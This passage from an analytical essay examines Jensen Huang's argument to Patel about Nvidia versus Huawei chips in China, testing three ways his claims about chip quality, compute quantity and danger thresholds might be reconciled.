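Huang had said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are far better, but also that China would do the same things without them. Patel challenged him on how both could be true. Huang replied that without a better choice, you "take the only choice you have". That explains why Chinese companies buy Huawei's Ascend chips, but not why they would achieve as much with them as with Nvidia's.

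There are three ways to reconcile the claims. The first is to take "better" to mean easier to program. Huang tried this, saying that Nvidia's chips were better because of their software and the developers around them. Good engineers could make up for that difference with extra work, but the chips also differ in computing power. One Vera Rubin package does as much 8-bit arithmetic as 17.5 Ascend 950s, and Huang conceded a moment later that selling Nvidia's chips would mean sending China computing power.

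The second is that China can make up for worse chips by using more of them. The two claims would then be consistent, because Huawei's chips would provide the same total compute as Nvidia's but be more expensive and less convenient. This argument relies on all four premises, and the fourth doesn't hold.

The third version of the argument is that China already has enough computing power to do whatever its critics fear, so extra chips would help its companies commercially without adding much to the danger. This threshold argument is consistent, and evidence about production can't refute it. It seems to conflict with Huang's insistence that the United States "should always have more", which suggests that more is worth having. He could answer that the United States needs the extra for its economy. But the threshold would then have to hold for every dangerous use, including those like automated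 hacking whose danger grows with the number of model copies running. Huang gave no figure for the threshold and no reason to think that the danger from such uses levels off.

His argument would be stronger if he dropped the second claim. He could grant that withholding Nvidia's chips deprives China of a good deal of computing power today, but argue that it leads to a stronger Chinese industry in ten years. He and Patel would then disagree about how soon AI becomes dangerous or decisive, and how soon China can make advanced chips in quantity.
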